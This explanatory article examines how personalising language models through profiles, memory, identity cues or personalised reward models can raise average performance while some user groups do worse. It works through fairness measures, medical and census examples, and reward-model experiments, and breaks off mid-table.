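# Who loses when language models personalise: group differences hidden by average gains

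## What does it mean for a group to lose from personalisation?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. Personalisation means changing a model's output based on information about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, shows two ChatGPT answers to the same question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without information about the user, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the user to work out which parts fit together. With that information, it named the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommended a specific trigger to buy.

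People lose from personalisation when they get worse results than the same system would have given them with no information about them. Most people would prefer the tailored answer, and personalisation may well help on average, but the average can rise while some people lose. The average is often all that anyone measures. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) looked at models that make predictions about people, for instance in medicine. It found that few studies measured the gain from personalisation, and that those that did measured it for the whole population rather than for each group.

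### Four ways to personalise a model

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) sorts personalisation methods by whether they act on the input, the model itself, or the training objective. Profiles, memory and identity cues all reach the model through its input. Training on individual preferences happens before the model receives that input.

The simplest method puts a profile in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with profiles of ten attributes, including age, gender, marital status, profession, economic status, health and preferences. Their software put the profile into ordinary language and attached it to the user's question, whatever its subject, so a school arithmetic problem could come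 with the user's marital status.

Memory draws on earlier conversations. In the version that Wang and colleagues built, a routing step first checks, from the question alone, whether the answer needs anything from the past. If so, the software compares the question with each stored conversation, using lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and places the three closest matches in front of the question. The added text therefore depends on what the user asks and how much the user has said before.

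A model can also infer who is asking without a filled-in profile, from cues such as a name, a stated attribute, a dialect or the chat so far. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3, an open model from Google, answers a yes-or-no health question. With no cue, the model answered yes. When the user's message included "I am" and a gender, it answered no for female, male and non-binary users. When the cue was a name, it answered yes only for male names. When the cue was an earlier chat by a real person of each gender, it answered yes for all of them. These cues come from the user's own words or account details, and the operator of the assistant may not have planned any personalisation.

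Training on individual preferences happens before the conversation begins, usually using a record of which answers a person chose over others. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) describes several forms the result can take. Training can produce a compressed representation of the user, which the model takes in alongside the text, or it can change the model's own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers can also build a personalised reward model, which predicts the answer a person will prefer and steers the assistant towards it. With these methods, the prompt may contain nothing about the user, so reading it may not reveal the personalisation.

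### Memory in the assistants of late 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the assistant saved during a conversation, often at the user's request. A year later, OpenAI let the model draw on past chats as well. Since June 2026, the company has been moving users to a system with a background process it calls dreaming, which combines many conversations into one set of notes and updates it over time. For example, the process rewrites a planned trip to Singapore as a past one after the dates have gone by.

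OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources ChatGPT may use to personalise its replies: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches the history only when context seems likely to improve the answer. Users can read a summary of what it has stored, and some answers come with a list of the sources used, though the list may be incomplete.

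Many people get personalised answers without having asked for them, because some companies turn memory on by default. The default depends on the company, the plan and sometimes the country. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats in spring 2025, accounts that already had memory enabled got the extension automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had to switch it on themselves. Claude's memory is on by default for the free plan and for individual subscribers, and off for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans (Anthropic, *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*). Google turned Gemini's memory on by default when it brought the feature to British users, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the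 UK*.

By default, Claude's memory leaves out subjects Anthropic considers sensitive, including health, race, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. This limits what a stored note can reveal, but it doesn't remove cues in the message itself, such as a first name or a turn of phrase.

In its June post, OpenAI judged the new memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences, and stays up to date. These are reasonable aims, but none of them involves comparing one group of users with another.

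### Baseline, gain and gap

Judging whether a group has lost requires comparing its results with a non-personalised baseline, which is the same system answering the same request without information about the user. When personalisation uses a profile or memory, the baseline comes from running the request again without it. If personalisation happens in training, the baseline requires a second model. Suriyakumar and colleagues, for example, trained one version of each model with people's group attributes and one without.

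Two conditions of the comparison, "the same system" and "without information", are hard to meet with commercial assistants. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini ask set questions through their own accounts, and sent the same questions to the bare models through a programming interface. When asked to recommend companies, the bare models named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in users' accounts. Some of this difference may come from the instructions and tools that a chat product adds to the model, rather than from personalisation.

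For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) kept the product fixed and varied memory. They had 160 Americans send each question from their own ChatGPT account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the difference between the two memory-off answers shows how much variation comes from chance. CITP note that with memory off, a model can often still see the user's full name, approximate location and some usage data. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of memory, while any effect of the name is present in both conditions.

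A subgroup is any set of users whose results are computed separately. Its group gain is its result with personalisation minus its result under the baseline, and a negative gain is a group loss. The gap is the difference between two subgroups' results under the same system. The worst-group gain is the smallest gain among the subgroups examined. Some of the literature, including *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025), calls this the "benefit of personalization" on the grounds that it is the least any group can expect to get.

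Take an assistant with 1,000 users, and suppose that without personalisation every one of them solves 50% of their tasks with its help. The developer switches personalisation on. For 800 users the share rises to 70%. For the other 200 it falls to 20%. The average gain weights each group gain by the group's share of users:

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−30) = 16 − 6 = 10 points

The average therefore rises from 50% to 60%, even though the worst-group gain is −30 points and the gap between the groups grows from zero to 50 points. A developer who looks only at the average will call the feature a success. The average would still have risen, to 56%, if the 200 had ended up solving nothing.

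### Lower level, smaller gain, actual loss

In the example, the 200 users end up lower than the others, gain less, and are worse off than before. With other numbers for the same two groups, any one of these can occur without the other two. Reports of unfair personalisation often establish only one of them and leave the reader to assume the rest.

| Case | 800 users | 200 users | 200 end lower? | 200 gain less? | 200 worse off than before? |
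|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% → 70% | 50% → 20% | yes | yes | yes |
| Lower level only | 60% → 70% | 30% → 50% | yes | no | no |
| Smaller gain only | 40% → 60% | 70% → 75% | no | yes | no |
| Loss only | 70% → 50% | 70% → 60% | no | no | yes |

In the "lower level only" case, personalisation has helped the weaker group most, so withdrawing it would hurt them. Someone who measured only the final 20-point gap might still recommend withdrawing it. The "loss only" case requires a feature that harms everybody. Whenever the average rises, a group that loses must also have gained less than the average, but a group can gain less than others and still be better off.

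The same pattern appears in real data. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep, and personalised it by adding sex and age group. It is a simple statistical model rather than a language model, but gains and losses are calculated by the same subtraction. The overall error rate fell from 20.4% to 19.4%. Women under 30 gained most, with a fall from 38.1% to 26.8%, but their error was still well above average. Women over 60 lost, with a rise from 19.3% to 21.9%. The model was still more accurate for them than for women between 30 and 60, who had gained but whose final error was 29.1%. Looking for losers among the groups with the worst final results would therefore have missed the women over 60.

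Men under 30 also lost, as their error rate rose from 23.9% to 26.7%. Before personalisation, their error rate was about 14 points lower than that of women their age; afterwards, the two were practically level. An audit of the gap between young men and young women would have counted this as an almost complete success, although part of the narrowing came from worse predictions for the men. There were only 49 men under 30, so their loss amounts to one or two additional errors.

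The gap between groups can be zero even when personalisation changes the answer for all of them. In the Gemma example, the model gave the same answer to all users who stated their gender, but the opposite answer when it had no cue. Weeber and colleagues had no agreed right answer to score against, so their result doesn't show whether anyone was worse off.

### Which minority?

The 200 users could be a minority in at least three senses. The word usually suggests a demographic group, such as one defined by ethnicity or age, but it can also mean a skill group, such as beginners among programmers, or a group whose tastes in answers are rare in the training data. Members of a small ethnic group may want the same answers as everyone else, and someone in the country's largest demographic group may have rare tastes, such as a preference for terse replies with no encouragement.

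Whether any group appears to lose also depends on how finely users are divided. In the sleep apnoea data, the losses appear only when users are grouped by both sex and age. When the results are combined by sex, weighted by group size, women gain about 1.2 points and men about 0.7. All three age groups also gain when users are divided by age alone.

The same can happen when groups are divided by taste or skill. Suppose the 200 users who fell from 50% to 20% are a preference minority, spread evenly across both sexes, all ages and all ethnic groups. Every demographic group then contains four winners for each loser, and its average rises by 10 points.

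## How can the average improve while a group does worse?

An average improvement can't show that nobody lost, though people who build personalised models often expect that nobody will. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, calls personalisation a "genuine Pareto improvement", in which people with unusual preferences get much better answers and people with common ones lose nothing. As evidence that personalisation works, Gârbacea cites LaMP, a benchmark on which personalised language models beat non-personalised ones by an average of 15–30%.

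### The arithmetic of the average

For any number of groups, the weighted average gain is:

average gain = share₁ × gain₁ + share₂ × gain₂ + …

Suppose that one group, with share p of the users, loses L points while everyone else gains G points. The average gain is then (1 − p) × G − p × L. It stays positive as long as

L < G × (1 − p) / p

The smaller the group, the more its members can lose before the average turns negative:

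| Group's share of users | Loss that cancels a 1-point gain for everyone else |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 20% | 4 points |
| 10% | 9 points |
| 5% | 19 points |
| 1% | 99 points |

In the example of 800 and 200 users, the 200 would have to lose 80 points to cancel the others' 20-point gain, but they started at 50%, so they can lose at most 50. In general, if the other users gain G points, a group that starts at b points can fall to zero without pulling the average below its starting level, provided the group's share of users is smaller than G / (G + b). Here that is 20 / 70, or about 29%.

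The average can improve while most groups do worse. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) trained a simple prediction model on UCI Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, with and without sex, race and immigration status. They tested both versions on 24,720 people whose records they had not used in training. Personalisation reduced the average error from 19.5% to 19.3%, but six of the eight groups, together 35% of the people, did worse, one of them by 2.8 points. Error fell by 0.4 points for one group of 14,939 white men, and because this group made up 60% of the people, its gain outweighed all six losses.

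The average also depends on how the evaluator weights the groups. In *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), seven assistants answered 1,000 requests based on real conversations with a Chinese assistant, once with a profile of the user and once without. A reward model trained on real users' behaviour predicted which answer the user would prefer. It picked the personalised answer in 45.2% of comparisons, which suggests that profiles do slightly more harm than good. About two-thirds of the users rarely or never rate answers, and for them the model mostly picked the answer written without a profile. For the groups the paper calls "expressive" and "critical", it picked the personalised answer more than 60% of the time. When Hong and colleagues gave all five user groups equal weight, the average rose to about 50%, which would suggest that profiles make no difference.

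### The sleep apnoea case in full

The sleep apnoea model of Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrates the weighted sum. The last column gives the change in each group's error rate as an approximate number of people.

| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 5 fewer |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | 1 more |
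| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 4 fewer |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 1 fewer |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | 3 more |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 5 fewer |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 11 fewer |

In this table, the model makes about 15 fewer errors in four groups and four or five more in the other two. The losses involve so few patients that another sample could easily have given a different result.

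The table also reports errors on the people whose records trained the model, but future patients are affected by its errors on new people. Suriyakumar and colleagues state that the effects are also present on test data, but the test results they report for this dataset look different. In that experiment, they held back a fifth of the records and evened out differences between groups in how common the disorder was, so the error rates aren't comparable with those above. Adding age and sex in the same way raised the average error by 1.0 point, so anyone checking the average on new patients would have seen that something was wrong. No group's error fell, and the worst-affected group's error rose by 9.6 points.

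They also trained a separate model for each of the six groups. This reduced the average test error by 7.0 points, but one group's error rose by 7.8 points. This is better evidence of a hidden loss than the training table, because it comes from people whose data was not used to train the models.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second medical case, predicting deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. On held-out patients, adding sex and race cut the average error by 1.4 points, to 27.1%, but raised the error by 2.7 points for black men and by 1.9 points for men whose recorded race was neither black nor white.

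### Two conditions and one number

Suriyakumar and colleagues express the expectation that nobody should lose as two conditions, which they call fair use. Let R(g, k) be the error rate for people in group g when the model receives k as their group, and R(g, 0) their error rate under the generic model, which is trained without group attributes.

Rationality: R(g, g) ≤ R(g, 0) for every group g

Envy-freeness: R(g, g) ≤ R(g, k) for all groups g and k

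Rationality means that no group would do better with the generic model, so no group has a negative gain. Envy-freeness means that no group would do better with the predictions personalised for another group. If both conditions hold, people can expect the best predictions by stating their group truthfully. If rationality fails for a group, its members would do better to withhold their group, and if envy-freeness fails, they would do better to claim a different one.

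In the kidney data, men in the "other" race category would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. Comparing the personalised model only with the generic one would have shown a disadvantage of 1.9 points. Checking for envy requires no extra model, because the evaluator can rerun the personalised model with the group attribute changed. With a language model, the evaluator could swap the profile in the prompt.

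Monteiro Paes and colleagues introduced the worst-group gain, which condenses the rationality condition into one number:

worst-group gain = min over g of [R(g, 0) − R(g, g)]

In the apnoea table it is −2.8 points, for men under 30. Women over 60 had more additional errors, but their loss per person was slightly smaller. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, a 2025 paper, instead adds the number of groups that violate rationality to the number of pairs that violate envy-freeness. This total shows how widespread the failures are, but a loss of a tenth of a point counts the same as a loss of 30 points.

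Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that their measure, the worst-group gain, can miss a group that both the generic and the personalised models serve badly, because the difference between the two models may be zero. An evaluator therefore needs each group's error rates as well as its gain.

Their mathematical results cover yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a prediction is correct. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* extends the theory to outcomes on a continuous scale, which matters for language models because evaluators often score answers by degree. The subtraction works the same way for any score, as long as a higher score means a better result for the user. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that some people may want a particular prediction more than an accurate one.

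### How training can sacrifice a group

A model can harm a group because it is too simple to represent how personal attributes combine, which statisticians call misspecification. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example in which a model must answer yes or no for each of 101 invented people. The right answer is yes for the 25 young men and 25 old women, and no for the 24 young women and 27 old men. The model has only age and sex to tell them apart.

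The generic model has to give everyone the same answer. "No" is right for 51 people and "yes" for 50, so the model learns to answer "no". It makes 50 errors, all on young men and old women.

The personalised model starts with a score a, adds b if the person is young and c if the person is female, and answers yes if the total is above zero. To be right about everyone, it would need:

- for old men, a ≤ 0
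- for young men, a + b > 0
- for old women, a + c > 0
- for young women, a + b + c ≤ 0

Adding the conditions for young men and old women gives 2a + b + c > 0. Adding the conditions for old men and young women gives 2a + b + c ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so the model must be wrong about at least one group. Training minimises the total number of errors, which here means being wrong about the smallest group, the 24 young women.

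Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but the young women go from no errors to 24, so every one of them now gets a wrong answer. Nothing in the training procedure singles out young women. If there had been 24 old men and 27 young women, the old men would have done worse instead.

Adding a term that applies only to people who are both young and female would let the model get all 101 right. More generally, Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that personalisation harms no group on the training data if the model does as well for each group as a model fitted to that group alone. This is why separate models for separate groups are appealing.

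The guarantee doesn't extend to new people, however, because a model has little data to learn from when a group is small. In another of their invented examples, a training sample contains 125 people from one group, and the correct answer is yes for 60 of them and no for 65. The generic model answers yes for this group and the personalised model answers no, so the personalised model makes five fewer errors. In the full population, the correct answer is yes for 130 people in the group and no for 120, so the personalised model makes ten more errors than the generic one. Errors of this kind may explain why one group did so much worse when every apnoea group had its own model.

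### Choosing a version by its mean score

Developers usually build several versions of a model and keep the one with the best average score. Suriyakumar and colleagues list this practice as another cause of harm. In their example, a generic model makes 40 errors, 20 in group A and 20 in group B, and the developer can personalise it with one of two features:

| Version | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total |
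|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Personalised, first feature | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Personalised, second feature | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A developer who wants the lowest total will choose the first feature. The paper describes this choice as harming group A, but its figures show no change for that group. Group A only misses the gain that the other feature would have given it.

Choosing between versions by their mean can also leave a group worse off. Suppose the developer of the assistant with 1,000 users is deciding between two versions. One raises everyone from 50% to 55%. The other, described earlier, helps 800 users and harms 200. The second version has the higher mean, 60% compared with 55%, so the developer keeps it, even though the first would have harmed nobody.

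### Which causes carry over to language models?

Developers of assistants compare prompts, memory designs and training methods, and the obvious way to choose among them is by average score. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) compares methods for adjusting a language model's sensitivity to toxic language to the individual user. Most of the methods brought the model closer to users' own sensitivity in most racial groups, but the best method differed by group. One worked well for white and mixed-race users, and another for Asian and Hispanic users. A third moved the model further from the preferences of mixed-race users. A developer who picks one method for everybody therefore also determines which groups benefit most, though the exact ranking is uncertain because the groups differed in size and the measurements relied on automatic toxicity scores.

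Small or unrepresentative samples also cause problems when developers train language models on data about users. The model may learn a pattern that is typical of the people in the data but wrong for others in the same group.

Misspecification is only an analogy when personalisation works through the prompt. The apnoea model has a few adjustable numbers, and training sets them by weighing errors in one group against errors in another. A large language model can represent combinations such as "young and female", and putting a profile in its prompt doesn't retrain it. If such a profile harms young women, a missing term is unlikely to be the reason. Strict misspecification is more plausible when developers train a small component to represent users, such as one that describes each person by a handful of traits.

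A prediction model trained with personal attributes can learn to ignore them, so training can always match the generic model's average on the training data, at least in the quantity that training minimises. Adding a profile to a prompt has no such safeguard and can lower the average. In *UXBench Pro*, the reward model rated the answers generated without a profile higher overall, so personalisation failed on average as well as for particular groups.

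The same study offers a parallel to the oversimplified model. Six of the seven assistants systematically wrote shorter answers when they had a profile. The more an assistant shortened its answers, the less often the reward model preferred them. Each of the six did worse with profiles in at least three of the five user groups. The seventh, GPT-5.5, didn't systematically shorten its answers and was the only one that gained in all five groups. Hong and colleagues suggest that a useful profile should change the content of an answer, while a general change of style can make it worse. With only seven assistants, the correlation doesn't establish that length caused the losses, and a reward model, not the users, judged the answers.

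Results can vary just as widely between individuals. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), 307 people described their attitude to privacy and then decided which permissions phone apps should get, such as access to the camera or contacts. GPT-4o decided on the same permissions twice, once without each person's description and once with it. With the description, the model's agreement with people's own decisions rose from 66.5% to 70.4%. Agreement rose by 54.6 points for one person and fell by 33.3 for another, though chance accounts for some of the spread because each person made only about 48 of the decisions in the analysis. A modest average gain, even within a group, may therefore be a poor guide to how personalisation affects a given member, although these individual changes don't show that any particular group lost.

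### Giving a losing group the generic model

The simplest repair is to give the generic model to any group that loses. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that this improves the average too. In the apnoea table, women over 60 and men under 30 would return to their original error rates, while predictions for the other four groups would stay the same. The overall error would be about 19.1%, compared with 19.4% when everyone gets the personalised model. The developer doesn't have to choose between the average and the worst-off group here, because the losses came from using one model for everyone and weren't necessary for the other groups' gains.

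The repair guarantees rationality, but it may not remove envy. In the kidney data, the generic model would lower the error for men in the "other" category by 1.9 points, while another race's personalised predictions would lower it by 5.6. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore also tried giving each group the best of the generic model, the personalised model and a model trained on that group alone. Black women had gained from personalisation, but the personalised model was still wrong for them 55.5% of the time. A model trained only on their data cut that error by more than 30 points.

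For an assistant that uses profiles or memory, the equivalent repair is to answer without them when they would harm the user. This is technically easy because the model doesn't change, but the developer has to know which users to exempt. If the losing group is defined by age or sex, the system still needs the user's age or sex in order to withhold it from the model. If the group consists of people with rare tastes, there may be no recorded attribute that identifies them. The developer also needs enough data to tell a real loss from chance.

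Another option is to let people decide. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) proposes systems that tell people how much they can expect to gain from personalised predictions and let them opt in or stay with the generic model. A switch that turns memory off gives users of an assistant the same choice, but they can use it well only if the company has measured how well memory works for people like them.

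### When the average changes because the users do

All the cases so far compare the same people with and without personalisation. Each group's share is therefore the same on both sides, so at least one group must gain if the average rises. When a comparison is between different people, the shares can differ, and the average can rise even though every group does worse, which is known as Simpson's paradox.

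Suppose that an assistant's memory lowers the success rate of experts from 80% to 75% and that of beginners from 40% to 35%. Experts like the feature, and make up 80% of the people who turn it on but only 20% of those who leave it off. The two averages are:

memory on: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 35 = 67%

memory off: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48%

Memory appears to add 19 points, although every expert and every beginner does five points worse with it. The apparent gain comes entirely from who chose to use memory. A developer can avoid the error by running the same requests with and without memory, or by assigning users to the two conditions at random.

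The mix of users can also change after the launch. In the example with 1,000 users, the average was 60% after personalisation, with 800 users at 70% and 200 at 20%. People who succeed with only a fifth of their tasks have good reason to stop using the assistant. If half of the 200 leave, the average among the remaining 900 is

(800 × 70 + 100 × 20) / 900 = 64.4%

The average has risen by 4.4 points, although nobody is served better than before. If the other 100 also leave, the average reaches 70%. Even a report that lists every group separately would then show no loss, because nobody from the worst-served group would remain in the results.

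If all 200 users keep their accounts but ask half as many questions, an average taken over requests also comes to 64.4%. The developer can guard against both effects by fixing the list of users and their weights before the feature launches, and by following up with those who leave or use the assistant less.

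## Why do models that learn individual preferences serve unusual tastes worse?

Users with rare tastes are often at a disadvantage even before personalisation. Developers train assistants on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the standard method pools everyone's choices, so common tastes count for more. Personalised methods add information about who made each choice. In experiments, some of these methods serve users with rare tastes far better than the pooled method, some make no difference, and some serve them worse.

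### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model gives every answer a score. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which for a single comparison is:

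loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the chosen answer's. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over all comparisons. In the pooled version, the formula does not identify the person who chose.

Suppose that 100 people compare the same long answer and short answer, and 70 of them choose the long one. If d is the long answer's lead in score, the average loss is:

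−0.7 × log σ(d) − 0.3 × log σ(−d)

This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, which means a lead of about 0.85. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any pair of answers, the probability the pooled model learns for an answer equals the share of people who chose it, and describes this as majority voting. The probability still reflects the 30 people who disagreed, but a model that has to pick one answer will pick the long one that the other 70 prefer, and will be wrong for all 30.

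Training the assistant itself can magnify the majority's advantage. It learns to write high-scoring answers but is penalised, with strength β, for departing from its earlier behaviour. The best possible assistant under this rule multiplies its original odds of writing the long answer rather than the short one by e^(d/β), where d is the long answer's lead in score. With β = 1, that factor is 7/3, which matches the vote. With β = 0.1, it is about 4,800, so the 30 people who prefer the short answer would almost never get it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey, calls this concentration on a few favoured answers "preference collapse".

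Collecting more choices doesn't solve the problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a proof that, even with unlimited data, a pooled model ranks answers by the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This ranking can differ from the one that would benefit people most on average.

A pooled model can still often predict what a user will prefer, because nearly everyone shares many tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that the best reward models, without any profile, identified the answer that suited a particular user 70–75% of the time, helped by general qualities such as clear structure. A model that received the user's actual criteria scored 98–99%, so personalisation could add more than 20 percentage points.

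### Why the minority's preferences are distorted more

Li and colleagues also prove that pooling misrepresents the smaller group more than the larger one. Let s be the majority's share of the choices, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that majority and minority users choose answer A. The pooled probability is s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₂, so its distance from each group's true preference is:

- for the majority, (1 − s) × |p₁ − p₂|
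- for the minority, s × |p₁ − p₂|

Suppose 90% of majority users and 20% of minority users choose A, and the majority makes up 80% of the data. The pooled probability is 76%, which is 14 points too low for the majority and 56 points too high for the minority. If the majority's share rises to 95%, the errors become 3.5 and 66.5 points.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues measured the effect with simulated users in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). GPT-4 played two groups with opposite preferences about the level of expertise in an answer, and the researchers trained one reward model on both groups' pooled choices. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the user's preferred answer higher. The last column averages the two groups' accuracy, weighted by each group's share of users.

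| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Minority accuracy falls by 28 points between the first row and the last, but the weighted average ends slightly higher. Chakraborty and colleagues weight the two groups equally, and their average falls from 68.6% to 56.8%. Everyone gets the same model here, so personalisation did not cause the minority's lower accuracy. The table gives the baseline that personalised methods have to beat.

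### Training for the worst-off group

An early remedy kept a single assistant for everybody but changed what its training rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed max-min training, which looks for the assistant that maximises the reward of whichever group currently gets least:

maximise, over all possible assistants, the minimum over groups of (expected reward for that group)

The method first sorts users into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, and retrains each model on its assigned users. After four rounds of assigning and retraining, every simulated user was in the right group. The method then trains the assistant by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and improving the assistant for that group.

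GPT-4 compared the resulting assistants with the original, untuned one on 50 prompts. One assistant was trained on a pooled reward model with ten majority users for each minority user. It beat the original in 55% of comparisons for the majority and 45% for the minority, so the minority may have been better off with the original. With max-min training, the figures were 57.5% for the majority and 60% for the minority. Differences of this size are uncertain with so few prompts.

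Max-min training works best when one answer can satisfy both groups. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the assistant learned to write short, positive reviews. When tastes conflict outright, as when one group wants long answers and the other wants short ones, a single assistant can only compromise, and raising the satisfaction of the worst-served group may lower the majority's.

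### Adding the user to the reward model

A personalised reward model scores an answer for a particular user, so it can rank the long answer first for one person and the short answer first for another. The simplest way to build one is to train a separate model on each user's choices, but that takes a lot of data from every user.

Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, trains one model for all users and learns an embedding for each user, a set of numbers that the model processes before the prompt. The embedding can be a component common to all users plus a personal offset, or a personal mixture of a limited number of shared components. During training, the method calculates the loss on each comparison twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with a generic one, and combines the two. New users get the generic embedding, which reflects common tastes, so a newcomer with rare tastes is in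 the same position as a minority user under the pooled model unless a written profile helps.

To test whether P-RLHF could learn a minority taste, Li and colleagues took the ten most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit summaries and replaced their choices with simple rules. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The personalised model learned to write longer summaries for the seven. For the other three it wrote nothing, which satisfies their rule perfectly but is useless as a summary. The experiment shows that P-RLHF can recover a minority preference when the group makes up 30% of users and the data are plentiful and perfectly consistent.

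Rare preferences are harder to learn when each user has made only a few choices. The 2026 social-choice survey notes that a separate model for each user is impractical in that case, so personalised methods describe all users with a small set of shared components. These components are learned from everyone's data, so one that distinguishes two large groups reduces the total loss much more than one that matters to 5% of users. A model with few components or little training may fail to learn the second kind and treat the unusual user as a majority user who sometimes chooses at random.

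Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, trace the problem to training data in which common preferences supply far more examples than rare ones. In one of their datasets, 500 simulated users supply 20 comparisons each. The most common type, 60% of users, contributes 6,000 comparisons, and each of the three rarest types contributes 500. Giving the model each user's identity lets it represent differences between users, but it still has far fewer examples of the rare types to learn from.

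### One unusual user and eight methods

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. The clearest example of a minority user is in Personal-LLM, a dataset that uses eight existing reward models in place of eight users. User 8 agrees with the majority vote only 33% of the time, so a single model trained on all users' preferences that learned to predict the vote perfectly would be wrong for this user about two-thirds of the time.

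The table shows each method's accuracy averaged over the eight users, its accuracy for user 8, and its largest drop in accuracy for any single user compared with the pooled model.

| Method | Average | User 8 | Largest fall for any user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 72% | 35% | – |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 40% | 26 points |
| Past choices retrieved into the prompt | 49% | 60% | 46 points |
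| User's ID added to the prompt | 73% | 36% | 7 points |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 72% | 35% | none |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | 72% | 81% | 36 points |
| Separate model for each user | 81% | 71% | 5 points |
| P-RLHF | 84% | 57% | none |

VPL infers a compact description of the user from past choices, and here its results are identical to the pooled model's for every user. GPO trains an extra component on many users' choices to infer a new user's preferences from a few examples. It did best for user 8, with a gain of 46 points, but user 2's score fell from 82% to 46%. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so neither is visible in the average.

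Training a separate model for each user doubled accuracy for user 8 and raised the average by nine points, while users 2 and 3 lost two and five points. The average hid these losses, which fell on people with common tastes rather than unusual ones. Their models may have learned less from one user's data than a shared model learned from everyone's. P-RLHF avoided losses because it learns from both individual and pooled data. It was the most accurate method on average and raised user 8's accuracy by 22 points, but only to 57%, which is not far above chance and well below everyone else's.

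Of the three datasets, only the Reddit summaries contain choices by real people. Dong and colleagues used the five annotators who contributed most, each of whom agreed with the majority vote at least 81% of the time. This group had no minority with different preferences, so personalisation could add little. With the full data, P-RLHF reached 68% and the pooled model 64%.

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a decline of up to 20% in safety and reasoning. They took a reward model that scored 92% on a standard test of safety judgements and 84% on a standard reasoning test, and trained it further on users' choices. On a dataset of six users with sharply conflicting preferences, separate models for each user fell to 82% and 77%. The pooled model, trained on the same choices, fell further, to 70% and 58%. The order was the same on the Personal-LLM dataset. The decline therefore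 seems to come from training on these preferences at all, and it was smaller with personalised models than with the pooled one.

### Two methods, opposite results for the minority

Zhao and colleagues tested personalised reward models on more users with far less data each. Their version of Personal-LLM has 100 simulated users with 20 training comparisons each. They defined the minority as the 15 users whose choices the other users would agree with least often. Their second dataset, DSP, contains answers in five styles. An academic style is popular with 60% of the users, a business style with 25%, and three other styles with 5% each.

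| Method | Personal-LLM, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, all | DSP, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 87.88% | 56.67% | 83.20% | 78.76% | 31.47% | 71.67% |
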